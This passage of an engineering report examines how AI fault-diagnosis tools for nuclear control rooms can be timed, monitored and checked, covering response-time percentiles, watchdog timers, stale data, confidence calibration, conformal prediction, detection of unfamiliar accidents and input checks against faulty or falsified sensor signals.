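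Crews also differ in speed. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a prototype that estimates the risk of operator error during procedures, follows NRC guidance and treats the time an action requires as a lognormal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. If the median were 510 seconds, one crew in 20 would take more than 808 seconds. Half of all crews would run out of time if they lost 90 seconds to a tool that timed out and had 510 left. For 19 crews in 20 to finish within 510 seconds, the median would have to be about 322 seconds.

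The budget must therefore use figures for a slow crew. The NRC similarly requires every crew's time in simulator trials, including the margin, to be less than the time available. It also cautions that the time intervals in an earlier edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard came from validation on analogue controls and may not suit digital ones. *ATIM* (2026) describes a model, calibrated with data from a digital nuclear control room, that uses the design of operators' screens to predict how long they take.

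Given these uncertainties, the crew should probably start its own diagnosis at the first alarm instead of waiting for the tool. It would then finish in 510 seconds even if the tool never answered. An answer that arrives after 30 seconds and takes 60 to check would still save 240 seconds, while one that arrives after 270 seconds would save nothing. The 30-second limit is still useful under this rule because operators who are used to prompt answers may wait anyway.

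### Why the slowest answers matter

The average response time is a poor guide to whether an answer will arrive in time during a particular event. If 95 answers take 2 seconds each and five take 60, the average is 4.9 seconds, but one answer in 20 misses the 30-second limit.

Percentiles show this better. To find the 95th percentile, engineers sort the measured times from fastest to slowest and take the one at position 0.95 × n, rounded up, where n is the number of measurements. At least 95 per cent of the answers took no longer than that. The median is the 50th percentile.

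A tool with a faster median response time can have a slower 95th percentile. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) compares language models that direct a humanoid robot. GPT-4o-mini had a median of 4.4 seconds and a 95th percentile of 13.0 seconds, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a median of 5.9 seconds and a 95th percentile of 8.5 seconds. For a task with a 10-second limit, Gemini would be the better choice even though it is usually slower.

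The 95th percentile is still too lenient for the running example. If 5 per cent of the tool's answers were late, it would miss the limit 216 times in a 12-hour shift. As with wrong answers, it takes 2,995 independent on-time answers to lower the upper bound on the late rate to 0.1 per cent. Timings from one quiet shift are not independent, because slow answers tend to cluster.

A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next request undercounts slow answers when the tool stalls. It would count a 60-second stall as one slow answer, but in service new plant data would keep arriving every 10 seconds during the stall, and three results would miss the 30-second limit. Engineers must also count requests that never finish as infinitely slow answers, because leaving them out would make a tool look faster the more often it failed.

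### Response times of recent tools

The most detailed measurements from a comparable tool are in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), which describes an assistant for electricity grid control rooms. A language model chooses analysis programs, and conventional software does the calculations. With eight people using the assistant at once, the median response time rose from 1.9 to 6.9 seconds, apparently because requests queued for a single graphics processor. Two of the 120 requests at that load timed out. The 95th percentile was 11.8 seconds, but the 99th is a timeout if timeouts count as infinitely slow. The one-user test had only 15 requests, so by the method above its 95th percentile is the slowest of them.

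Other tools are slower. *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025) reports that the average time taken by an assistant for local power networks depends on the type of request and the model. Even a small model can be slow. In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), a very small language model running on local hardware took about half a minute to process an alert.

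| Tool | Typical time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Grid assistant, one user (Mylonas and colleagues) | 1.9 s (median) | 3.3 s |
| Grid assistant, eight users (Mylonas and colleagues) | 6.9 s (median) | 11.8 s |
| Local power network assistant (*One Request, Multiple Experts*) | 7.8 to 46.8 s (averages) | – |
| Alert handling (*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*) | 33 s (average) | 45 s |
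| Reactor diagnosis, four models (최) | 11.5 to 136 s | – |

Few response times are available for nuclear systems. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, had language models take a reactor simulator through a trip and restart with 66 actions. The runs took an average of 228 seconds with one model instance and 220 with three that divided the work. These averages include failed runs, and the systems operated the simulated controls rather than advising an operator. One module of NuHF-Claw needs up to 150 seconds for a complex scenario. Xiao and colleagues list response time as future work and aim for "microsecond-level responsiveness", which is far faster than any operator could use.

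Responses can also get slower during a shift. In one run described in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, the median response time rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85.0 seconds late in it, because the model had to reprocess a growing conversation at every turn. A timing test at shift turnover would miss this if it started with an empty conversation. The plant could clear the conversation at set times, but it also has to time every answer during operation.

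CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, may do this with an assistant for one of its control rooms. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant, which is meant to help the operators of a detector that the ALICE experiment needs to record any physics data. When the detector develops a fault, the operators have to compare alarms, logs and instructions from several systems under time pressure. The assistant would search approved documents and past incidents and suggest a next step. In the pilot, it could read data but not send commands.

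Mermer and colleagues plan to test the assistant on response time and availability. Software would log how long each request took and how busy the system was, and a dashboard would show the median and 95th-percentile response times and the periods when the assistant missed its targets. Their target is a 95th-percentile response time "below a few seconds" with one operator using the assistant. This is vague, and responses could be much slower under heavier use, as they were for the grid assistant. They also plan to compare how long operators take to diagnose faults with and without the assistant. A nuclear plant would need the same comparison, because a fast answer is of little use if checking it takes as long as an unaided diagnosis.

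### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A frozen tool cannot report that its answer is late, so other software has to detect that it has stopped responding. The usual method is a watchdog timer, which the tool resets by sending a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the timer runs out, the watchdog puts the tool into safe mode.

In the running example, the tool could send a heartbeat with each result, every 10 seconds, and the watchdog could count down from 25 seconds. One missed heartbeat would then have no effect, but two in a row would trigger safe mode 25 seconds after the last heartbeat received, within the 30-second limit. A 12-second countdown would catch a frozen tool sooner, but a result that was 3 seconds late would cause a false fallback.

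The watchdog must run outside the process it monitors, because a fault that freezes the process can also freeze a timer inside it. A separate program on the same computer would survive that fault but not a power failure or an operating system crash, so a separate computer is better. The display also needs its own timer so that it can remove old advice whenever messages stop. Without one, a network failure may prevent the command to enter safe mode from reaching the display, and the old advice will stay on the screen.

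The tool should send a heartbeat only when it completes a result. If it runs several tasks at once, one task could keep sending heartbeats while the task that produces diagnoses is stuck. The tool should also number each heartbeat so that the watchdog can reject repeats.

*Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) describes a research prototype from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. In the prototype, software detects abnormal readings on a simulated reactor, and a separate language-model agent proposes a response. The detector can keep working while the agent deals with an incident, but the agent may process new alerts late or miss them. The detector's heartbeat would still look normal, so the agent needs a separate one.

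### Late answers and old data

A quick answer can still be out of date if the tool computed it from old data. Three time stamps distinguish an outdated answer from a late one: when the instruments took the readings, when the model started and when the answer appeared.

data age = t_start − t_readings

response time = t_answer − t_start

With the running example's limits of 10 seconds for data age and 20 for response time, the check works like this:

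| Case | Readings taken | Model starts | Answer appears | Data age | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 14:00:00 | 14:00:04 | 14:00:06 | 4 s | 2 s |
| Late answer | 14:00:00 | 14:00:04 | 14:00:49 | 4 s | 45 s |
| Old data | 13:40:00 | 14:00:04 | 14:00:06 | 1,204 s | 2 s |

A response-time check alone would pass the third answer, although it describes the plant as it was 20 minutes earlier. Distinguishing late answers from old data also helps engineers find the fault, since a late answer suggests a problem with the model or its computer, and old data suggests a problem with the link from the plant.

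The time stamp on the readings should come from the plant's data system. If the tool stamps data on arrival, old readings will look new. The clocks also have to agree. If the plant's clock runs 15 seconds ahead of the tool's, readings that are 20 seconds old will appear to be 5 seconds old. A negative data age clearly indicates a clock error. When an answer depends on several signals, the check should use the oldest. It will still miss a frozen data link that puts new time stamps on old readings, so the tool also needs to test for normal fluctuation, as described for the shift test.

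An answer can still become outdated after it appears. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests language models on text that changes while they work and measures how long each answer stays in force after it has become wrong. In a software-debugging scenario, one model with a median response time of 2.4 seconds answered everything correctly without time pressure, but in the timed test its answer was outdated for 51 of 120 seconds. A model that took 0.23 seconds had an outdated answer in force for 2 seconds, but it was right only 42 per cent of the time even without time pressure.

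Some systems deliberately reuse an old answer. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a language model sets the policy for scheduling autonomous vehicles' computing tasks, and the system keeps the last policy or uses a default if a new one would arrive too late. That is reasonable for scheduling, where a slightly outdated policy may still work well. In a control room, the last answer before an alarm will usually be "no abnormal condition", which is the worst one to leave on the screen. The display in the running example should remove each result after 30 seconds unless a new one has replaced it.

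Documents go out of date too, and a tool can apply an old procedure to current plant data. Mermer and colleagues plan to give each document a version and a period of validity, and to withdraw or mark any that a newer one replaces. The operator would see the version and date next to the answer.

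## Can the tool's own confidence show when to distrust it?

A confidence score can flag doubtful diagnoses of faults that were in the model's training data. It is much less dependable when the fault is new or a sensor gives a false reading, which is when the crew most needs a warning. In the running example, the faulty thermometer led the tool to give wrong diagnoses for an hour with a confidence score of 0.97.

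### Where the score comes from

Most fault classifiers calculate their scores with a function called softmax. The network produces one raw number, z, for each possible answer. The tool in the example has 21 possible answers: the 20 abnormal conditions and "no abnormal condition". Softmax turns the raw numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_21)]

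If the raw number is 6 for a loss of cooling, 2 for a feedwater leak and 0 for each of the 19 other events, the score for a loss of cooling is 403 / (403 + 7 + 19) = 0.94.

The score depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. If every number were 5 lower, the score would still be 0.94, even if the lower numbers meant that the data fitted none of the answers well. Because the scores must add up to 1 over the listed answers, the tool still gives a listed diagnosis for a fault that is not on the list. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, point out that neural networks tend to give such inputs a score near 100 per cent.

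Agreement among several models is another measure of confidence. Engineers can train five copies of the network from different random starting points and compare their answers. If the five scores for a loss of cooling are 0.97, 0.95, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes five such models that predict how fast an instability grows in a fusion device. When the researchers sorted the test cases into four groups by how much the models disagreed, the average error was higher in each group with more disagreement.

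Engineers can also change the input slightly, for instance by adding typical sensor noise, and see how often the diagnosis changes. A diagnosis that changes when a pressure reading shifts by 0.1% deserves little trust.

None of these measures would have detected the faulty thermometer. All five models would receive the same false reading, and small random changes to that reading would still leave it about 10 °C too high.

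The simplest approach with a language model is to ask how certain it is. The reply, such as "90 per cent", is generated text like the rest of the answer and need not match how often the model is right. Software can instead read the probability that the model assigned to each word, but this measures how likely the wording is, so two phrasings of the same diagnosis split the probability between them. Making the model choose a letter from a fixed list of conditions avoids this problem and produces scores much like a classifier's. Another option is to ask the same question ten times and count the matching answers, which would take about 2 to 23 minutes at the speeds 최 measured for the Korean models.

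Checking the confidence scores in 최's software would take far more than the 15 or so cases in that trial. Even 15 correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent, so they cannot distinguish a model that is right 99 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent.

If a tool reports its confidence as a single score, a low score does not show why the tool is uncertain. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) distinguishes between uncertainty due to noisy measurements and uncertainty about faults missing from the training data. Waiting for a few more readings may average out the noise, but it will not help a model that was not trained on the fault.

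### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the diagnoses with a score near 0.90, for example, about 90 per cent should be correct. To measure this, engineers sort test events into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of events in each band:

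ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|

where n_b is the number of events in band b and N is the total. Here is an invented test of 1,000 events:

| Score band | Events | Average score | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | 800 | 0.98 | 792 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 150 | 0.82 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.70 | 50 | 0.55 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

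ECE = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0135

An average gap of 1.35 percentage points is small, so this model is well calibrated on these events.

If a model's scores are too high overall, engineers can correct them without retraining it. They divide every raw number by the same constant before applying softmax, choosing the constant that makes the scores best match how often the model is right on a separate set of events. Dividing by 2 would lower the score of 0.94 in the earlier example to 0.48. The diagnosis would stay the same, because dividing doesn't change which raw number is largest.

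A model's scores are calibrated only for the mix of events in the test set. Suppose that conditions A and B look alike and the test set contains equal numbers of each. For a certain pattern of readings, the model scores B at 0.80 and A at 0.20, and these scores are accurate for the test set. If A happens 50 times as often as B in the real plant, the odds in favour of B fall from 4:1 to 4:50, and a diagnosis of B would be right only about 7 per cent of the time. Such a mismatch is realistic because developers often simulate many examples of rare faults so that the model can learn them.

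Calibration can also change as conditions move away from the training data. *UQ-SHRED* (2026) compares eight ways of estimating uncertainty for models that work from a few sensors. Five methods had the smallest calibration errors on a test run close to the training conditions, and all five did worse on a run further from those conditions. One method's error rose from 3.8 to 18.1. The other three methods improved. A method chosen for its good calibration in the simulator may therefore be a poor choice for the plant.

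### Answering only above a threshold

A tool can withhold any diagnosis whose score is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of events for which it gives an answer, and its error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. For the same invented test of 1,000 events:

| Threshold | Events answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
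| 0.90 | 800 | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 950 | 38 | 95% | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 adds 150 answers, and 30 of them, or one in five, are wrong, compared with an overall error rate of 4 per cent. Since the lower threshold adds four right answers for each wrong one, it is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. In a control room, a wrong diagnosis can send the crew into the wrong procedure, while a missing one leaves them to work without the tool, so the higher threshold is probably better.

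Scores near 0.90 can cross the threshold from one 10-second result to the next, so the tool also needs a rule for how many low scores in a row trigger safe mode.

Now add 20 events of a fault that was not in the training data. Any answer the tool gives for them is wrong, because the right one is not on its list. Suppose 12 of them score above 0.90 and the other eight score below 0.70. With a threshold of 0.90, the tool now answers 812 events and gets 20 wrong, so its error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. That is still low, but the tool gave a confident wrong diagnosis for 60 per cent of the new-fault events.

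The calibration error would not reveal the problem either. If the new events have the same average scores as the others in their bands, the error only falls from 1.35 to 1.34 percentage points. The gap in the lowest band grows, but the gap in the top band shrinks and offsets it, because the scores there go from slightly too low to slightly too high. Engineers therefore have to test unfamiliar faults separately and report how many of each kind the tool catches.

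A Korean study, *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026), used a strict threshold to decide which forecasts to accept for familiar accidents. The researchers trained a model to forecast up to 72 hours of a severe accident, one that damages the reactor core. The training data came from MAAP, an established but slower simulation program, and covered one type of accident at one reactor design. The researchers scored each forecast by the average distance between its predicted states and the training data, allowing for correlations between pressures, temperatures and levels. They accepted a forecast only if its distance was below the threshold, and sent the other scenarios to MAAP.

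Forecasts for 36.8 per cent of the 550 scenarios in the final test passed the threshold. Without the threshold, 3.8 per cent of forecasts were less accurate than a flat line at each quantity's average. None of the accepted forecasts were that inaccurate, but 8.8 per cent of them still broke a limit on errors in the temperature of the coolant leaving the core. Some, for example, got the peak temperature wrong by more than 100 °C, or the time when the temperature passed a critical value wrong by more than an hour.

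Zero bad failures in about 200 accepted forecasts still leaves a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 1.5 per cent on the rate of bad failures. The result is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold's strictness by comparing options on the same scenarios.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the operator a list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set, with a guarantee of how often the list contains the right one. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores make the lists longer. For the running example, the method would work as follows:

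1. Engineers choose an acceptable error rate, α, here 5 per cent.
2. They set aside n events that the model did not see in training, here 199. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the score that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, calls this a common and natural choice. A high value means that the right answer got a low score.
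3. They sort the 199 values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 200 × 0.95 = 190. Suppose the 190th value is 0.85.
4. For a new event, the tool lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the score is no more than 0.85. In other words, it lists every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.15.

If a loss of cooling scores 0.62, a feedwater leak scores 0.30 and nothing else reaches 0.15, the tool lists the first two. The guarantee is

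P(the list contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

If the new event comes from the same source as the 199 calibration events, its value is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. So the chance that it falls among the lowest 190 is 190/200, or 95 per cent.

The length of the list is a measure of confidence. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), which applies the method to railway equipment, treats a list with one fault as a highly confident diagnosis. It argues that a list of two is still useful because it narrows the cause. A control-room crew could check two candidates against the entry conditions in the procedures. A list of eight would help little, so the tool might as well enter safe mode.

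The 95 per cent is an average over all events, so the list could include the right answer 99 per cent of the time for common faults but only 60 per cent of the time for a rare one. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each condition separately, but then each condition needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration events, where α is the error rate. That is 19 events for an error rate of 5 per cent and 99 for 1 per cent. The 20 abnormal conditions in the example would need at least 380 or 1,980 events in total.

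The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration events and the new event were equally likely to have occurred in any order. A new kind of accident breaks this assumption because the calibration set contains nothing like it. The list cannot contain the right diagnosis, so coverage for that accident is zero, whatever α the engineers chose. If the new accident gets a score of 0.95 for a loss of cooling, the tool will list only a loss of cooling, which would look to the crew like the most confident answer the tool can give.

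Smaller changes can also weaken the guarantee. Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, lists simulator runs with shared starting conditions, sensor drift, ageing equipment and operators who act differently from the simulation. Aseeri recommends recalibrating periodically on recent runs that represent the plant. Engineers must also calibrate on whole events, because successive readings are not independent.

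Nuclear engineers have only recently begun to use conformal prediction. A March 2025 review, *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, reports no known use of it to quantify uncertainty in the field. Aseeri's work appeared in June 2026.

### Tests on unfamiliar faults

Researchers usually test for unfamiliar faults by leaving some types of accident out of the training data. Aseeri did this with NPPAD, a public set of simulated reactor accidents, and trained the model on four families: loss of coolant, steam generator tube rupture, steam line break and feedwater line break. Aseeri's method compares the model's internal representation of recent data with the closest matches from training. If the distance exceeds a threshold at any point, the method rejects the whole run as unfamiliar. Aseeri set the threshold by conformal calibration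 on 142 runs of the known accidents, with an added safety margin.

Kim, Chae and Koo simulated three accidents on a simulator at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and left each one out of the network's training in turn. They used OpenMax, a method that compares the network's raw outputs with their average for each trained accident. If the outputs are far from all of these averages, OpenMax shifts weight from the trained accidents to an extra answer, "untrained".

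Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) also used NPPAD in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, but their detector is separate from any diagnostic model. It learned only what normal operation looks like, and it flags readings far from that. They then added small false drifts to the sensor data. They were concerned with cyberattacks, but a slowly drifting instrument could produce similar data.

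| Test | Unfamiliar input | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aseeri | Rod withdrawal, rod insertion, load rejection, letdown line break | About 100% of runs | 3.8% of known runs |
| Aseeri | Moderator dilution | 8.8% of runs | 3.8% of known runs |
| Kim, Chae and Koo | Steam line break, three versions of the network | 99%, 89% and 38% | Accuracy on known accidents fell by up to 1.4 points |
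| Kim, Chae and Koo | Tube rupture or loss of coolant | 100% | Accuracy on known accidents fell by up to 1.4 points |
| Ohemeng and Sheldon | 17 types of accident | 96.6% of readings | 0.98% of normal readings |
| Ohemeng and Sheldon | Sensor drift of half a standard deviation | 1.5% of readings | 0.98% of normal readings |

Detection rates vary far more than false-alarm rates. In Aseeri's test, the method rejected 3.8 per cent of familiar accidents, within the 5 per cent target. The conformal guarantee limits these rejections but sets no minimum for how many unfamiliar accidents the method catches. A plant could therefore have a guaranteed limit on false fallbacks and still miss nearly every case of moderator dilution, in which water slowly dilutes the neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant. Aseeri attributes the misses to gradual changes in the readings, which stay close to those of known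 accidents.

Accidents that resemble each other cause the same difficulty. Aseeri retrained the model four times, leaving out a different known accident family each time. The model detected nearly all runs of the omitted family in three cases, but only 36 per cent when the omitted family was steam line breaks, which share features with tube ruptures. A model is most likely to misdiagnose new faults that resemble familiar ones, and these are also the hardest to reject.

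Setting the false-alarm target too low can disable the detector. With a target of 1 per cent and the safety margin, Aseeri's method needed about 222 calibration runs. It had only 142, so the threshold became infinite and the method accepted every run. Without the margin, it detected about 63 per cent of unfamiliar runs and wrongly rejected 1 per cent of known ones.

The three networks that Kim, Chae and Koo tested on steam line breaks differed only in their activation function, a simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. All three had diagnosed the trained accidents with 100 per cent accuracy, so a test on familiar faults would not have revealed that one of them would miss most of the unfamiliar ones. These are also best-case figures, because the researchers tried several values of a setting in OpenMax and reported the one with the highest average accuracy, which included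 accuracy on the untrained accident. They acknowledge that nobody could do this for an unforeseen accident, and suggest leaving out a known accident to find a reasonable value.

A plain softmax threshold compares poorly with more specialised methods. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, compared methods on vibration data from a simulated pump. They counted an answer as correct if the model identified a familiar condition or rejected an unfamiliar one. With their fullest set of input data, the softmax threshold was right about 76 per cent of the time and OpenMax about 92 per cent. Their own method, which also measures how well the model can reconstruct the data, reached 99.7 per cent. Aseeri found a smaller gap when comparing several scores from one model. The nearest-match distance ranked a random unfamiliar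 run as more unusual than a random familiar one 88 per cent of the time. The other scores, including the highest softmax score, did so at most 82 per cent of the time.

Ohemeng and Sheldon's high detection rate comes from an easier task, because most accidents look very different from normal operation. The detector still missed almost all of the small sensor drift, flagging drifting readings hardly more often than normal ones. Its false-alarm rate applies to each reading, so a tool that checked the plant every 10 seconds would raise about 42 false alarms in a 12-hour shift. Aseeri's method avoids this by counting each run once, and Aseeri intends it to start only after an alarm or a reactor trip.

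Aseeri's method took about 290 seconds to reject most unfamiliar runs, because it needs 30 readings taken 10 seconds apart before it can produce a result. In the running example, the crew may have only 600 seconds to diagnose the problem and act. If the tool showed a diagnosis within its 30-second limit, the warning that the accident was unfamiliar would come more than four minutes later.

### Should anyone read the score as a probability?

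The most direct warning about confidence values comes from Adelard, a London consultancy that advised the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) calls a confidence value "at best an approximation" and advises engineers not to interpret it as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. This advice is not a regulatory requirement.

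Adelard mainly argues that a confidence score has many of the same weaknesses as the diagnosis it is supposed to check, because the score is either part of the AI model or depends on the model's outputs. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on detection of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning plant data unlike the training data, and recommends studying the consequences of a missed case in the plant's hazard analysis.

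Levy and Perl take the opposite view on reliability calculations, since their method estimates failure rates from the scores of wrong answers. To assess one type of diagnosis, it averages the estimates for a random sample of inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The method treats scores as measurements whose spread engineers can study, like the spread in the strength of steel samples, and does not take a score of 0.97 to mean a 97 per cent chance of being right.

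The best evidence for this method is that its results closely matched exact calculations for aircraft collision avoidance, but those networks had only about 300 neurons. Exact calculation takes too long for much larger networks, so nobody can check the method this way on a large diagnostic model. The method also assumes that scores are normally distributed. Levy and Perl say this may not hold, for example, for language models that receive text with random typing errors.

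Adelard's warning is sound for scores read as probabilities. A score that was accurate in the simulator can be badly wrong in a plant with a different mix of faults, and the faulty thermometer produced a score of 0.97 for a diagnosis that had no chance of being right. But a threshold only requires a score that puts answers in a useful order, and a poor probability can still do that. The fusion models disagreed most where their errors were largest, and Jeong and colleagues used a distance score to remove all the worst forecasts.

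Engineers can then measure reliability by counting mistakes. In the invented test, the tool answered 800 events above the 0.90 threshold and got eight wrong. If the engineers fixed the threshold before the test, this gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1.8 per cent on the error rate for similar events. The bound would be equally valid if the scores ran from 0 to 50, because the engineers use the score only to choose which answers to count. Adelard warns against calculating the error rate from the scores themselves, which here would mean taking the average score of 0.98 and concluding that the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The two figures are close only because the invented model is well calibrated.

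Counting mistakes does not help with faults that are missing from the test, and the experiments on unfamiliar accidents give no reason to expect that the score will be low for them. The tool in the running example should therefore show a diagnosis only if the score is high and the tool's inputs and outputs also pass checks by separate software. If the display shows the score at all, it should not present 0.97 as a 97 per cent chance that the diagnosis is right.

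## What can be checked from outside the model?

Software outside the model can test the plant data before it reaches the model, and the diagnosis before it reaches the crew. In Adelard's terminology, an environment monitor tests the inputs and a behaviour monitor tests the outputs. A health monitor instead tracks the model's internal state, for example through its confidence score.

In the running example, an environment monitor would compare the faulty thermometer with a second one on the same line. A behaviour monitor would find that the tool has diagnosed a loss of cooling although the cooling flow is normal.

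### The operating envelope

Monitors need limits to test against. Adelard bases them on three regions of operating conditions:

- In the **safe region**, the system stays safe, according to the hazard analysis.
- In the **effective region**, specifications and tests indicate that the system works.
- The **operational envelope** covers the conditions in which designers expect the system to run normally.

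The tool's operating envelope should lie inside both the safe region and the effective region. For an advisory tool, the safe region could be the conditions in which the crew has time to recognise wrong advice and recover from it. A slow leak at 30 per cent power might then be in the safe region but outside the effective region, because nobody has tested the tool at that power. With a very fast event, the tool might usually be right, but the crew would have no time to recover if it was wrong, so the event would be outside the safe region.

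The model can still give a wrong answer when the plant is inside the envelope. Adelard warns that AI models can fail on isolated cases within a region where they otherwise perform well, and that tests may miss these cases.

Software must also be able to check whether the plant is inside the envelope. An operator knows what "steady operation at power" means, but a monitor needs a rule, such as reactor power above 90 per cent, a change of less than 2 percentage points in the past hour, and no reactor trip. Adelard expects that designers may have to accept a narrower envelope so that software can check it. At the extreme, they could allow only inputs they have already tested, but the tool would then lose the ability to handle new cases, which is a main reason for using AI.

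A narrow envelope can exclude many of the abnormal events the tool was built for, even if the plant rarely operates outside it. Suppose engineers restrict the tool in the running example from 20–100 per cent power to steady operation above 90 per cent. They would have far fewer conditions to test, and the plant might spend 95 per cent of its time within the new envelope. But if 30 per cent of abnormal events happen during power changes, the crew would have no advice from the tool in those events.

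### Checking the inputs

Simple rules can catch many bad readings. The limits in this table are invented and apply to the thermometer on the cooling line:

| Check | Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Between 5 and 95 °C | A broken wire that gives a reading of 400 °C | A bias of 10 °C |
| Rate of change | At most 0.2 °C per second | A jump of 10 °C between two readings | A drift of 10 °C over a day |
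| Agreement | Within 5 °C of the second thermometer | A bias of 10 °C in one thermometer | The same bias in both |
| Plant mode | Power above 90 per cent, no trip | Accurate data from a start-up | A bad reading at full power |

The limit on how fast a reading can change has to allow for real accidents. Temperatures and pressures can change much faster after a pipe break than in normal operation, so a monitor with a tight limit would reject true readings just when the crew needed a diagnosis. Engineers should base the limit on the fastest credible event, even though the monitor will then miss more instrument faults.

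Two thermometers can show that a reading is wrong, but not which one. If one reads 41 °C and the other 51 °C, the tool should withhold any diagnosis that depends on them. With a third thermometer at 40 °C, the monitor can use the middle value and flag the one at 51 °C. Many quantities have only one sensor, but software can often estimate them from other measurements, as PRO-AID does with heat balances.

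The plant-mode check is meant to catch data that is accurate but unlike the tool's training data. For example, low flow in a line may be normal during start-up, but a tool trained only on full-power data could diagnose it as a fault. The check should also cover equipment status, because taking one pump out for maintenance can change the normal readings of many sensors.

Readings can also pass every check individually and still form a combination that was absent from the model's training data. Wang, Lin and Dinh developed a test for this in neural networks that represent a reactor. In their case studies, the test could distinguish unfamiliar data if they chose suitable thresholds and methods of estimating uncertainty. Such a test can still miss unfamiliar accidents that resemble known ones, as Aseeri's method did.

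### Falsified signals

An attacker can pass all the simple checks with false readings, for example by replaying a recording of real ones. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence on data from PUR-1, a 10-kilowatt research reactor at Purdue University.

Researchers trained a neural network only on data from normal operation. It used the past 30 seconds of eight signals to predict the neutron count, a measure of reactor power, five seconds ahead. They then created recordings in which the reactor appeared to shut down while it was still at high power. In the simplest version, only the neutron count was false. In the hardest version, the count, its rate of change and the positions of all three control rods were false, and only the signals that show whether the rods are moving were true.

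The software raised an alarm if the average prediction error over the past 5 or 60 seconds exceeded a threshold. It correctly classified more than 93 per cent of the seconds in the attack recordings. On recordings of normal operation, including fast power changes and real emergency shutdowns, it raised false alarms in less than 1 per cent of seconds.

The published figures imply that about a third of the seconds in the attack recordings contained false data, so software that never raised an alarm would have been right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the detector. The detector caught about 80 per cent of the seconds that contained false data. Most of those it missed came at the start of each attack, before the false power reading began to fall. It detected every attack once the reading fell.

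During ordinary operation, the false-alarm rate was 0.81 per cent. Over a 12-hour shift, that would mean about 350 seconds of false alarms, which could be a nuisance.

Dahm and colleagues also wrote simple rules to identify which signals were false. One rule calculates how fast the neutron count is changing and compares this with the reported rate. When only the count was false, all the points that the detector had flagged broke this rule. When the rate was false too, none broke it, but about a quarter broke the rule that power should not vary much while the rods are still. When the rod positions were also false, 94 per cent of the flagged points showed the reported rod position changing without any rod movement. Genuine fast power changes and emergency shutdowns broke none of the rules.

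The last two rules depend on the rod-movement signals, which the simulated attacker did not alter. A replay that included them would probably have passed all three rules. One defence against replays is to add a small, known disturbance to the process and look for it in the readings, since an old recording will not contain it. But this makes control less efficient, and an advisory tool cannot disturb the plant.

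The study covers one small reactor and one kind of attack. Dahm and colleagues leave slow sensor drift and scaled readings to future work, so the results do not show that the method would catch the faulty thermometer.

Their definition of a successful detection also suggests how to set thresholds for ordinary sensor faults. False data does harm only once it differs enough from the truth, and the alarm must come before then. For the running example, engineers could add a growing bias to simulator recordings until the diagnosis changes. If it changes at 7 °C, a 5 °C threshold on the difference between the two thermometers leaves a 2 °C margin.

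### Checking the diagnosis

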